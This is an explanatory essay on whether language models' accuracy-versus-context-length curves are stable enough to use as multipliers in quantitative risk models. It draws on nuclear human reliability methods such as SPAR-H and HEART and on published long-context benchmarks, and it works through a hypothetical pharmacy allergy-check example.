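# Are Length-Degradation Curves Stable Enough to Use as Risk-Model Parameters?

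## What a length curve is and how a risk model would use it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, tend to make more mistakes as the text they work from gets longer. A model may correctly answer a question about a two-page memo, then get the same question wrong when the memo sits among four hundred pages of other material. A length-degradation curve, or length curve, plots accuracy against the amount of text. If errors grow with length in a regular way, risk analysts could use one factor to convert an error rate for short inputs into a rate for long ones, without repeating the whole test at every length. Whether the curves are regular enough for that has to be tested, and the answer may differ from one model or task to another.

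Concern about the effect became common after *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that models often missed the one useful document among ten to thirty when it was near the middle. Its inputs were thousands of tokens long (tokens are the word pieces into which models divide text), whereas *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures curves at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens.

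### Tokens, context length and the context window

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. According to Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window*, 200,000 tokens fill about 500 pages. In token counts, K means thousand and M means million.

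The rule is rough because each model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, may split the same text differently. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 and warned users that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as under Opus 4.6. A document of 128K tokens under Opus 4.6 could therefore be about 173K tokens under Opus 4.7. Anyone who compares the two models "at 128K tokens" may be comparing them on different amounts of text.

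Context length is the number of tokens in a model's input on one call. It usually exceeds the length of the user's document because it includes the instructions, descriptions of any available tools, and the markers that separate messages. In a conversation, it also includes earlier messages and replies, so it grows with every turn even when each question is short.

The context window is the largest context length a model accepts. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the reply counts against the same limit, so a long answer leaves less room for input. The document lists a 1M-token window for several models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. When an input is too long for the window, the software around the model determines what happens. Huang and colleagues' test program cuts text from the middle until the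 rest fits, while some chat applications drop the oldest messages first. A point on a length curve beyond the model's window therefore reflects lost text as well as any effect of length, and a different program would have produced a different point.

### Reading a length curve

The numbers below are invented. They describe a made-up model that answers questions about documents, with the same questions at every length.

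| Context length (tokens) | Accuracy | Error rate | Error rate relative to 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 32K | 95% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 128K | 90% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 512K | 76% | 24% | 6.0 |

The drop in accuracy from 96% to 90% by 128K may look mild to a buyer. But the error rate, which a risk analyst needs, more than doubles over the same range, from 4% to 10%. Both columns hold the same information, but when accuracy starts high, a small loss is a large relative rise in errors.

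The table has no row for 64K, so an analyst who needs that error rate has to estimate it. A straight line between 32K and 128K gives about 6.7% if the plot spaces lengths evenly by tokens, and 7.5% if each doubling takes up the same distance, which is how most researchers draw these curves. The difference between the two estimates is small here but grows as the measured lengths lie further apart, and either estimate fails if accuracy drops suddenly between those lengths.

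Published curves rarely come in this form. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives the accuracy with no added text and then only the differences from it, so −59.0 in a row that starts at 96.0 means an accuracy of 37.0. Other papers summarise many models at once. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32K and 128K across 26 models. To turn that figure into a multiplier, an analyst needs to know a given model's starting error rate, because a loss of 10.4 points roughly triples an error rate of 5% but raises a rate of 40% by only about a quarter.

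Not every score can be converted into an error rate. Huang and colleagues score each task from 0 to 100, but several tasks award partial credit and the headline figure averages over many kinds of task, so subtracting it from 100 does not give the probability of a wrong answer. In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a retrieval software company, tested 18 models and found that when the text was ambiguous, Claude models tended to decline to answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. An accuracy curve counts both as failures. In a hospital or a bank, declining to answer may only waste a few minutes, while a confident wrong answer may do much more harm, so the analyst has to decide which failure the curve should count before using it.

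A length curve also describes one model on one task in one setup, with only the length changing. Chroma kept the question and the relevant passage fixed and varied the amount of irrelevant text around them. In logs from real use, other things change along with length. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that their failed runs usually have longer contexts than their successful ones, largely because error messages and abandoned attempts pile up in the history. A plot of success against length from such logs would slope downward even if length did no harm.

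### Where the error rate enters a risk model

A quantitative risk model estimates how often a harm will happen and how bad it will be. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. They took the approach from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which use probabilistic risk assessment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes this method as a combination of event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with a triggering event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safeguard or an operator can succeed or fail. A fault tree begins with the accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk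 Modeling* (2026) explains that once every branch of an event tree has a probability, the analyst can calculate how often each outcome will occur.

A model's error rate is one of those branch probabilities. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses the model from the table to read each patient's whole record and flag dangerous allergies before a pharmacist hands over a drug. Each year, 200 prescriptions would injure the patient if they went through. The model misses the allergy in 4% of these cases, and the pharmacist fails to catch 10% of the cases the model misses. The expected number of injuries is 200 × 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.8 a year. Multiplying that by the cost of an injury gives the expected annual loss.

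The 4%, however, came from records of 8K tokens, and patients with long histories may have records of 128K. The simplest repair is a correction factor:

adjusted error rate = nominal error rate × length multiplier

The nominal error rate is the rate at a baseline length, here 8K, before any correction. The length multiplier, listed in the last column of the table, is the factor by which the error rate changes between the baseline and the longer input. At 128K the adjusted rate is 4% × 2.5, or 10%, and the expected number of injuries rises from 0.8 to 2.0 a year if all the records are that long. If only three in ten are, the expected number is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 2.0, or 1.16. Engineers use multipliers in the same way for stress and workload in human reliability analysis, which *KRAIL* (2024) defines as a systematic way to evaluate the likelihood of human errors in complex systems.

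At high error rates, the formula can give probabilities above 100%. For example, a nominal rate of 40% times a multiplier of 6 gives 240%. Applying the multiplier to the odds of an error instead avoids this problem. The formula also adjusts only the model's error rate for length. A pharmacist is probably more likely to miss something in a very long record too, and if so, the true figure is above 2.0 a year even if the model's multiplier is correct.

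Few of the numbers in a risk model are exact, so Murray and colleagues give each parameter a most likely value and a range. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every parameter, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. A length multiplier has to enter the model in the same way. If the analyst believes that the multiplier at 128K lies between 1.5 and 4, the pharmacy's expected injuries lie between 1.2 and 3.2 a year, before accounting for uncertainty in the other parameters.

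Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the multiplier depends on the AI model's role in the scenario. In the pharmacy, the model is a safeguard, so a cautious analyst leans toward a high multiplier. Murray and colleagues have applied their method mostly to cyber attacks, where the model helps the attacker. If it makes more errors on long inputs, it helps the attacker less, so a high multiplier lowers the estimated risk. An analyst who reused the high pharmacy multiplier there would understate the danger.

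### One number in place of many tests

A company could instead measure the error rate at every length that matters. Huang and colleagues' full protocol uses about 1,711 million tokens per model, roughly 45% of them for the 1M-token inputs, and this covers only one configuration of the model. A company with three prompts and four tasks would have twelve curves to measure. At eight lengths each, that is 96 tests, which it would have to repeat whenever the vendor released a new version. If it could trust a length multiplier, the company would run only the twelve tests at the short baseline length and calculate the other error rates.

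A test at one length cannot replace the curve, because real inputs have no typical length. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* found mean contexts from 34.6K to 64.7K tokens, depending on the model, its mode and whether the run succeeded. Individual runs vary more widely than these means. A risk model has to cover the full range of lengths, and the rare very long inputs often matter most.

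### What "stable enough" has to mean

A risk model gets this saving only if the multiplier holds outside the test that produced it. "Stable" refers to several properties here, and a curve can have some without the others.

- Is the shape regular, so that a few measured lengths tell the analyst what happens between them and a little beyond?
- Does the curve carry over to the next version of the model?
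- Does it carry over to other prompts and settings?
- Does it carry over to other tasks?

There is reason to doubt each of these. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.7's overall score fell from 30.1 at 128K tokens to 7.0 at 256K. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models did worse at 4K tokens than at 8K, which a steadily rising multiplier cannot describe. A new model version can change the tokenizer, so the same token count may cover a different amount of text. Settings such as the amount of reasoning before an answer may also matter. Models that reasoned at length lost less in Huang and colleagues' tests, though the paper presents this as a correlation. Degradation also varied by task. GPT-5.2 kept a nearly perfect score for learning from examples in its input, while its retrieval score fell by almost half.

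These failures differ in severity. An analyst can work around an irregular shape by replacing the formula with a table that has one multiplier per length, provided the table still holds for the next version and the next task. If the curve changes with each task, the analyst needs one multiplier per task, which is manageable for a company with four tasks but impractical for a general-purpose assistant. If the curve changes with every release, the company must measure it again each time, and the multiplier no longer saves any measurement work.

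To answer all of these questions, the analyst tests whether the multiplier predicts errors, within its stated range, in a case it was not fitted on. In the pharmacy example, again with invented numbers, the analyst has fitted a multiplier of 1.5 to 4 at 128K on the old version of the model. The vendor ships a new version, and an inexpensive test at 8K puts its nominal error rate at 3%. The analyst therefore predicts an error rate of 4.5% to 12% at 128K, and records that prediction before running anything at that length. If the new version gets 40 of 500 long questions wrong, or 8%, the multiplier has passed. If the new version gets 90 wrong, or 18%, the multiplier has failed, however well it fitted the old data. A good fit to the old data is weak evidence because a flexible enough formula can pass through any four points.

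The range given for the multiplier must also be narrow enough to inform a decision, because a very wide range would pass nearly every such test and be useless. In aviation, Murray and colleagues note, the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A risk estimate helps there if it can show whether a design meets that requirement. If the pharmacy chain will accept three injuries a year, a multiplier between 1.5 and 4 gives 1.2 to 3.2 injuries, which doesn't show whether the chain would stay within its limit. A multiplier between 2 and 3 gives 1.6 to 2.4 injuries, all below the limit.

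The analyst's choice of new case also matters. If a multiplier correctly predicts the errors under a reworded prompt, that is evidence that it holds across prompts for that model and task. The multiplier would still need testing on the next model release and on an agent that builds up its own context over fifty steps, which are the cases where an analyst would most like to avoid a new round of testing.

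## Defining the multiplier: the precedent in human reliability analysis and the choice of scale

An analyst can test a multiplier only after specifying which error it multiplies, the starting length and the scale. Human reliability analysts have faced the same problem since the 1970s, because they could not stage every combination of stress, bad instructions and short time and count a control-room crew's mistakes. They call the conditions that multiply an error rate performance shaping factors. A length multiplier would treat length as another such factor, applied to a language model instead of a crew.

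### How SPAR-H calculates an error probability

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H) method. The version discussed here is from *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005). The analyst first classifies the task as diagnosis or action. Diagnosis covers thinking, such as working out why a pressure reading is falling, and has a nominal error probability of 1 in 100. Action covers carrying out a decision, such as turning a switch, and has a nominal probability of 1 in 1,000. Most events need both, and Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out.

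The analyst then rates eight factors, each of which has a few fixed levels. These are the multipliers for diagnosis:

| Factor | Levels and multipliers |
|---|---|
| Available time | inadequate: failure certain; barely adequate: 10; nominal: 1; extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | extreme: 5; high: 2; nominal: 1 |
| Complexity | high: 5; moderate: 2; nominal: 1; obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Experience and training | low: 10; nominal: 1; high: 0.5 |
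| Procedures | missing: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5; nominal: 1; symptom-oriented: 0.5 |
| Ergonomics | missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | unfit: failure certain; degraded: 5; nominal: 1 |
| Work processes | poor: 2; nominal: 1; good: 0.8 |

Whaley and colleagues include excessive workload in the stress factor and describe its extreme level as a "stress performance cliff", where most people's performance deteriorates drastically. They tell analysts to leave a factor at 1 unless it clearly drives performance in the case being analyzed.

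Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault while unexpected alarms sound (high stress, 2), the fault is moderately complex (2) and the written procedure is confusing (5). The product of the multipliers is 20, so the error probability is 0.01 × 20, or 0.20. When three or more factors are adverse, the SPAR-H worksheets replace that simple product with a corrected formula, in which N is the nominal probability and M is the combined multiplier:

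error probability = N·M / (N·(M − 1) + 1)

Here that gives 0.20 / 1.19, or about 0.17. The analyst then raises the figure if the crew has already failed at a related task, and checks that it is not below a minimum value.

In SPAR-H, the analyst also treats the calculated probability as the mean of a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, and chooses the beta distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond that mean. For small probabilities, its first parameter is about 0.5, and the second follows from the mean. For a nominal diagnosis error probability of 0.01, the second parameter is 0.5 × 0.99 / 0.01, or 49.5. The middle 90% of that distribution runs from about 0.00004 to 0.038, a nearly thousandfold range.

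The width of the range depends only on the calculated probability. Two tasks with the same calculated probability get the same distribution, even if one multiplier came from experiments and the other from a guess. A length multiplier needs its own range, because the analyst can estimate its uncertainty from test results.

### Where the numbers came from

SPAR-H's developers took most of their multipliers from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a 1983 handbook of error probabilities for nuclear plant tasks. Twelve years after the first version of SPAR-H, *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traced each multiplier to its source because the official documents did not explain the values clearly.

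The complexity multipliers are the closest analogue to context length. THERP lists the probability that an operator responds wrongly when several alarms sound together as 0.0001 for one alarm, 0.001 for three, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. These values form a length-degradation curve for human operators, with alarms in place of tokens. The developers took three alarms as the baseline, which produced multipliers of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5, and then applied these to every kind of complexity. A crew that struggles with a subtle fault and only two alarms therefore still gets a multiplier derived from alarm counts.

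Other values have less evidence behind them. In the 1995 version, the developers gave an operator unfit for duty a multiplier of 25 as a cautious placeholder, because they had little evidence on degrees of unfitness. They gave poor crew communication a 10 because they thought it resembled poor training. Both values later changed. The multipliers below 1, which credit good conditions, mostly came from expert judgement, and Boring and Blackman write that these have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data. The multiplier for missing procedures rose from 10 in 1995 to 50 in 2005 because the developers had matched the same condition to a different entry in the handbook.

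THERP's treatment of extreme stress rests on little data, because experimenters cannot ethically make operators fear for their lives. THERP sets the probability of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.25, while SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 gives 0.05. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the underlying data may not combine by multiplication and that the method does not guarantee valid estimates.

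### How well the multipliers match what people do

*Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR-H* (Liu and Li, 2014) tested the method in a microworld, a simplified simulation that people operate in a laboratory, varying task complexity, available time, experience and time pressure. Participants made more errors than SPAR-H predicted under the different combinations of conditions, but the relative effects of experience and stress agreed with its multipliers to some extent. The ratios therefore held up better than the absolute rates, which is mildly encouraging for a length multiplier because a company would measure its own nominal rate and borrow only the ratio.

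In the same experiment, the effect of complexity depended on how much time and experience people had, so a fixed complexity multiplier cannot capture it. If length behaves the same way in a model, its multiplier will differ between easy and hard questions.

Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, reviewed the method for use in the petroleum industry and found that its factors overlap and some of its multipliers are inconsistent. In an earlier study by Boring, analysts' ratings of available time and stress correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis tasks, probably because a shortage of time is itself stressful. A missing procedure multiplies the error rate by 50, but a procedure that the crew ignores multiplies it by only 5, although the crew works without a procedure in both cases. THERP puts the chance of failing to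 diagnose a fault within 10 minutes at 0.5, but SPAR-H's developers left that entry out and took their "barely adequate time" multiplier of 10 from the 20-minute entry. Laumann and Rasmussen suggest adding a level with a multiplier of 50. They describe their proposals as work in progress, and most rest on a reading of the literature, so the paper shows that experts can disagree by a factor of five but doesn't establish which value is right.

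Overlap between factors matters particularly for length. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) starts from a correlation of 0.588 between stress and complexity in trouble reports from Korean nuclear plants. If the two usually occur together, the data behind the complexity multiplier already include some of the effect of stress, and an analyst who multiplies by both counts that part twice. The paper's adjustment lowers each multiplier from 5 to 2.59, so a crew facing both conditions at their worst would get a combined multiplier of 6.7 instead of 25. The exact figures depend on the convenient assumption that the multipliers are normally distributed with equal spread, but the direction of the correction does not.

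Long inputs have the same problem. Patients with long records usually take more drugs and have more conditions, so their records are harder to read for reasons beyond length. If the pharmacy chain estimates its length multiplier from real records and then applies a separate multiplier for complicated patients, it will count some of that difficulty twice and overstate the error rate.

### HEART and the rules for combining factors

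Channel-capacity overload, a condition in the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams published in 1986, resembles context length more closely than anything in SPAR-H. It occurs when a person receives more separate pieces of information at once than they can take in, and its maximum multiplier is 6. HEART has 38 conditions, with maximum multipliers from 1.02 to 17, according to *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a review by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the NRC.

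A HEART assessor also judges how far each condition applies, as a proportion between 0 and 1, and calculates its effect as (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1. Overload has a maximum multiplier of 6, so at half strength it multiplies the error rate by (6 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 3.5. This continuous scale suits length better than SPAR-H's fixed levels, since token counts vary continuously. The maximum of 6 describes human error, however, and is not evidence of how a model handles 128K tokens.

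HEART and SPAR-H both multiply the effects of different conditions together. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of these methods, who mostly attributed this choice to historical convention and offered no strong mathematical reason for it. The few papers that examine the question directly tend to support adding the effects, though most of the underlying experiments tested only one or two conditions at a time. Nearly all the interviewees believed that the factors interact, so Baweja and colleagues called for more experiments and did not settle on a rule.

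The NRC's newer method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA), mixes the two approaches. The analyst first combines up to three basic causes of error, such as missing information or an unfamiliar situation, into a base probability. Other conditions then modify it through weights, and the rule adds up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1:

combined modifier = 1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …

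Weights of 5 and 2 give a modifier of 6, where SPAR-H would give 10. The final error probability is the base probability multiplied by the modifier and divided by a factor for the chance of recovery. Even this gentler rule can produce probabilities above 1, which are impossible. In simulations by Baweja and colleagues, this happened in between about 1% and nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of mental failure.

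The choice of rule can decide whether the pharmacy chain stays within its limit of three injuries a year. In the invented example, the length multiplier at 128K tokens was 2.5 on a nominal error rate of 4%. Suppose that scanned, badly formatted records also double the error rate. Multiplying gives 4% × 2.5 × 2 = 20%, or 4.0 injuries a year if every record is long and scanned. The IDHEAS-ECA rule gives 4% × 3.5 = 14%, or 2.8 injuries. An analyst in this position should test the model on long scanned records instead of relying on either rule. If that is too expensive, the risk model should include both figures.

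### Naming the failure event

Whaley and colleagues note that SPAR-H offers guidance only on quantifying human failures, not on finding or modelling them, so the event must already be defined. A length multiplier also needs a defined event, and "the model gets it wrong" is too vague. In the pharmacy, the event might be that the record contains an allergy to the prescribed drug and the model's reply does not flag it. A blank or cut-off reply may belong on a separate branch of the event tree, because the pharmacist can see the gap and check the record by hand.

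The definition of failure can determine whether the multiplier is above or below 1. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* tested 35 open-weight models on questions about generated documents and scored several kinds of failure separately, including fabrication, which means inventing an answer about something the documents do not contain. GLM 4.7's overall error rate rose from 13.6% at 32K tokens to 16.8% at 128K, a factor of 1.2, while its fabrication rate fell from 17.6% to 10.5%, a factor of 0.6. A risk model that used the overall error rate to estimate fabrication would get the direction of the length effect wrong.

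The study also separates questions that need one document from questions that combine facts from several. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, the error rates on the two types are nearly the same at 32K tokens, 7.1% and 6.9%. At 200K they are 18.3% and 39.3%, so the multipliers are 2.6 and 5.7. The pharmacy's event looks like the first type if the allergy appears on one line, but it is the second type if the model has to connect a reaction in one note with a drug name in another.

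### Fixing the baseline length

SPAR-H's baseline for diagnosis is a control-room crew with about 30 minutes to work out what has gone wrong. The developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed said such a reference level was hard to define, especially for conditions that improve performance, because nobody could say what "better than normal" meant. A reference context length is easier to define, since the analyst can pick a number of tokens, but the choice still matters.

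The baseline has to be the length at which the company will measure the nominal error rate of every later version. In the invented table in the previous section, the error rate at 128K tokens is 2.5 times the rate at 8K but only 2.0 times the rate at 32K. An analyst who tests a new version at 32K and then applies the 2.5 multiplier from the 8K baseline will overstate its error rate at 128K by a quarter. The nominal rate also has to come only from inputs of the baseline length, because a rate from a mixture of short and long records already includes part of the length effect, and the multiplier would count it again. Whaley and colleagues give the same warning about people. They say an analyst should not mark down a task for both time and complexity when it takes longer because it is complex, unless each is a problem in its own right.

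The multiplier is unstable when the baseline has very few errors, and undefined when it has none. GLM 4.5 got 97.40% of answers right at 32K tokens and 87.43% at 128K, so its error rate rose from 2.60% to 12.57%, a factor of 4.8. But the study shows each model at its best temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of its replies), chosen separately for each length. GLM 4.5's accuracy at 32K varied by 1.28 points across the four temperatures. If its baseline error rate had been 1.28 points higher, the factor would have been 3.2, a third lower, though the change would hardly show on a plot of accuracy. Holding settings constant across lengths and asking enough questions at the baseline to count a reasonable number of errors would remedy this.

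### Points, rates or odds

An analyst can describe the same decline as a loss of percentage points, as a ratio of error rates or as a ratio of error odds. The odds of an error are the probability of being wrong divided by the probability of being right, so an error rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. These three scales can rank two models in opposite orders. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in the document study fell from 69.76% at 32K tokens to 42.08% at 128K, which looks far worse than GLM 4.5's decline:

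| | GLM 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at 32K | 2.60% | 30.24% |
| Error rate at 128K | 12.57% | 57.92% |
| Accuracy lost, in points | 10.0 | 27.7 |
| Error rate multiplied by | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Error odds multiplied by | 5.4 | 3.2 |

Llama lost almost three times as many points as GLM, but as a ratio of error rates, GLM's decline was more than twice as steep. Both comparisons are correct, and the right one depends on its use. A company that asks each model 1,000 long questions should care about points, because Llama will make 277 more mistakes than it would on short questions and GLM only 100 more. A length multiplier has to apply to new nominal rates, so it should use the scale on which the change varies least from case to case.

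When errors are common, multiplying error rates can give probabilities above 100%. GLM's factor of 4.8, for example, would raise Llama's error rate from 30.24% to about 146%. Which model declined more also depends on whether the analyst counts errors or correct answers. At 128K, GLM kept 90% of its correct answers and Llama kept 60%, so Llama declined more by that measure, but GLM declined more by the ratio of error rates. Odds ratios rank the two models the same way in both cases, because if the odds of an error rise by a factor of 5.4, the odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor.

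The formula for odds takes three steps. With a nominal error rate N, the odds are N / (1 − N). Multiplying by M gives M·N / (1 − N). To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

adjusted error rate = [M·N / (1 − N)] / [1 + M·N / (1 − N)] = M·N / (1 − N + M·N) = N·M / (N·(M − 1) + 1)

The last expression is identical to SPAR-H's correction for several adverse factors, which was designed to keep probabilities from exceeding 1. Because the formula multiplies the odds, the result can approach 1 but never exceed it, whatever N and M are.

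SPAR-H applies this formula only when at least three factors are adverse, so adding a third adverse factor can lower the calculated probability of failure. For a diagnosis with missing procedures (50) and extreme stress (5), the simple product is 0.01 × 250, or 2.5, which the analyst caps at 1. Adding a moderately complex fault (2) triggers the formula, which gives 5 / 5.99, or 0.83. Multiplying the odds in every case removes this jump.

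The table gives a rough idea of how well each scale predicts error rates. It applies the change measured in one model to the other model's error rate at 32K and compares the result with that model's observed error rate at 128K.

| Scale | Llama's error rate predicted from GLM's change (actual 57.9%) | GLM's error rate predicted from Llama's change (actual 12.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 40.2% | 30.3% |
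| Ratio of rates | 146% | 5.0% |
| Ratio of odds | 70.0% | 7.8% |

Odds come closest in both cases but are still off by 12 points in one and 5 in the other. Two models picked because they disagree cannot establish that odds are best in general. They do show that the right scale reduces the error but does not make one model's multiplier safe to use on another.

The choice of scale hardly matters for rare errors, because their odds and rates are almost equal. In the pharmacy example, the rise from 4% to 10% is a rate multiplier of 2.5 and an odds multiplier of 2.7. If a new version has a nominal rate of 3%, the rate multiplier predicts 7.5% at 128K tokens and the odds multiplier predicts 7.6%. If the nominal rate were 30%, the predictions would be 75% and 53%. Analysts rarely know in advance how high the next nominal rate will be, so odds are the safer default.

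Odds are easy to misread. A manager who hears that the odds of an error rise 3.2 times may assume that Llama makes 3.2 times as many errors, when it makes 1.9 times as many. The risk model can use odds internally and report ordinary error rates. A constant odds multiplier is also only a working assumption. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a language model that guesses is still right a quarter of the time, so its error rate levels off near 75%, while the rate predicted by the formula keeps rising towards 100%.

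The pharmacy's full parameter would be an odds multiplier of 2.7 at 128K tokens, relative to a baseline of 8K, for failing to flag an allergy in the record. The earlier range of 1.5 to 4 for the rate multiplier becomes about 1.5 to 4.6 in odds. The entry would also name the model version, its tokenizer, the prompt and the settings.

### What the precedent supports

Nuclear regulators have worked for decades with multipliers that came partly from a 1983 handbook and partly from the judgement of a few experts. These multipliers were good enough for how regulators used them. Baweja and colleagues report that, in the developers' view, a plant's risk assessment does not always need precise human error rates, since many operator errors barely affect the total risk and the calculation carries each figure's uncertainty through to the final result. Some developers treated a high number mainly as a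 sign that conditions needed improving. A length multiplier could be just as rough and still serve that purpose, for example by showing that 128K-token records need a second check.

The precedent is weaker on how long a multiplier stays valid, because human operators change slowly. Laumann and Rasmussen argue that old studies of people in danger are probably still good evidence, since the effects of fear on performance are unlikely to have changed much. Even so, they want SPAR-H's values revised using knowledge of how control rooms work now. A language model can change much more in a single release, and every user of the old version may move to the new one within weeks, so a multiplier may be out of date after one update.

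Nuclear analysts also relied on expert judgement because experiments on people are slow and expensive and, in the conditions that matter most, unethical. These obstacles don't apply to a model, which can answer 500 questions at 128K tokens in an afternoon. An analyst can borrow the structure of SPAR-H, with its named event, fixed baseline and distribution of possible values, but has little reason to fill it in by expert judgement when tests can measure the values.

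## Measuring a curve in which only length changes

To measure a length multiplier, an analyst has to make the input longer without changing anything else that affects the answer. This is difficult because the added text may resemble the evidence, contradict it or push it further from the question. Analysts usually fix a set of questions with their evidence, choose the padding (irrelevant text that lengthens the input) and the lengths to test, vary where the evidence sits, run each test more than once and score the replies. In the pharmacy example, the question is whether the prescribed drug is safe, the evidence is the line that records the allergy, and the padding is the rest of the patient's record.

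### Fixing the question and the evidence

The analyst should ask the same questions at every length, so that differences in difficulty are not mistaken for an effect of length. The evidence also has to be complete at the shortest length. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 at 256 to 2,048 tokens, always keeping a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. A 256-token window may cut out one of those facts, so part of the HotpotQA drop may come from the model guessing on incomplete evidence.

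The padding must not contain the answer either. Dhara and Sheth removed any chunk that included the answer's exact words, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. Chroma searched its padding for the ten passages closest to each question and checked them by hand.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asked a question about it. The rest of the text, the padding, came from either Paul Graham's essays or research papers. For each combination of needle, padding topic and padding order, Chroma tested each model at 8 lengths and 11 needle positions, which gives 88 pairs of length and position. The total of 194,480 calls is exactly 2,210 times 88, which is consistent with one call per pair. Chroma set the temperature to 0 where it could and used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies.

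Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, but the slope depended on the text. Chroma wrote eight needles for each topic and used embedding models to measure how similar in meaning each was to its question. At short lengths, the stronger models found even the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the more similar ones. A pharmacy's model may therefore have a flatter curve for "allergic to penicillin" than for "came out in hives after the last antibiotic", even with the same padding.

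Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. When the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some had a larger effect than others, and the differences grew with length.

All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the padding's sentences than when it left the essays and papers intact. Chroma doesn't explain why, but an analyst who pads with shuffled sentences will probably get a flatter curve than real documents would give. The effect of topic was less consistent. Among the essays, models found needles about research papers much more easily than needles about writing, but among the papers they found both kinds about equally well. Chroma cautions that two topics are too few to generalize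 from.

In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, then asked them again with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better on the short version. Two lengths are too few to show the shape of a curve, and the full histories sometimes contained distractors, so the difference in scores is not due to length alone.

Chroma's retrieval software shortens a model's input by selecting relevant passages, so the company benefits if buyers believe that long inputs harm performance. It published its code, so others can check the results. The newest models it tested were from the GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, and OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An analyst should not reuse Chroma's slopes for current models, but the conditions that changed those slopes are still worth controlling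 in a new test.

### Padding with whitespace and hidden text

Ordinary prose always has some content that could distract a model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tried to remove that content and keep only the length. Its researchers took short problems of four kinds: adding up variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and coding (HumanEval). They put the evidence first and the question last, with one of three kinds of padding in between:

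- essays by Paul Graham
- whitespace
- masked text, which the model's attention mechanism skips, so that the model reads only the evidence and the question but at their original distance from each other

A fourth version put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question. In a check of whether the models could still find the evidence, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 97% of the MMLU problems word for word, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays.

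The table shows Llama's accuracy with 30,000 tokens of padding. The figures in brackets are odds multipliers relative to no padding, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Task | No padding | Essays | Whitespace | Masked text | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96–97% | 11.0% (194) | 48.0% (26) | 47.0% (36) | 77.0% (9.7) |
| GSM8K | 85.5–87.8% | 75.5% (2.3) | 80.5% (1.7) | 66.5% (3.1) | 78.4% (1.6) |
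| MMLU | 62.8–63.2% | 39.0% (2.7) | 43.0% (2.3) | 41.7% (2.4) | 43.5% (2.2) |
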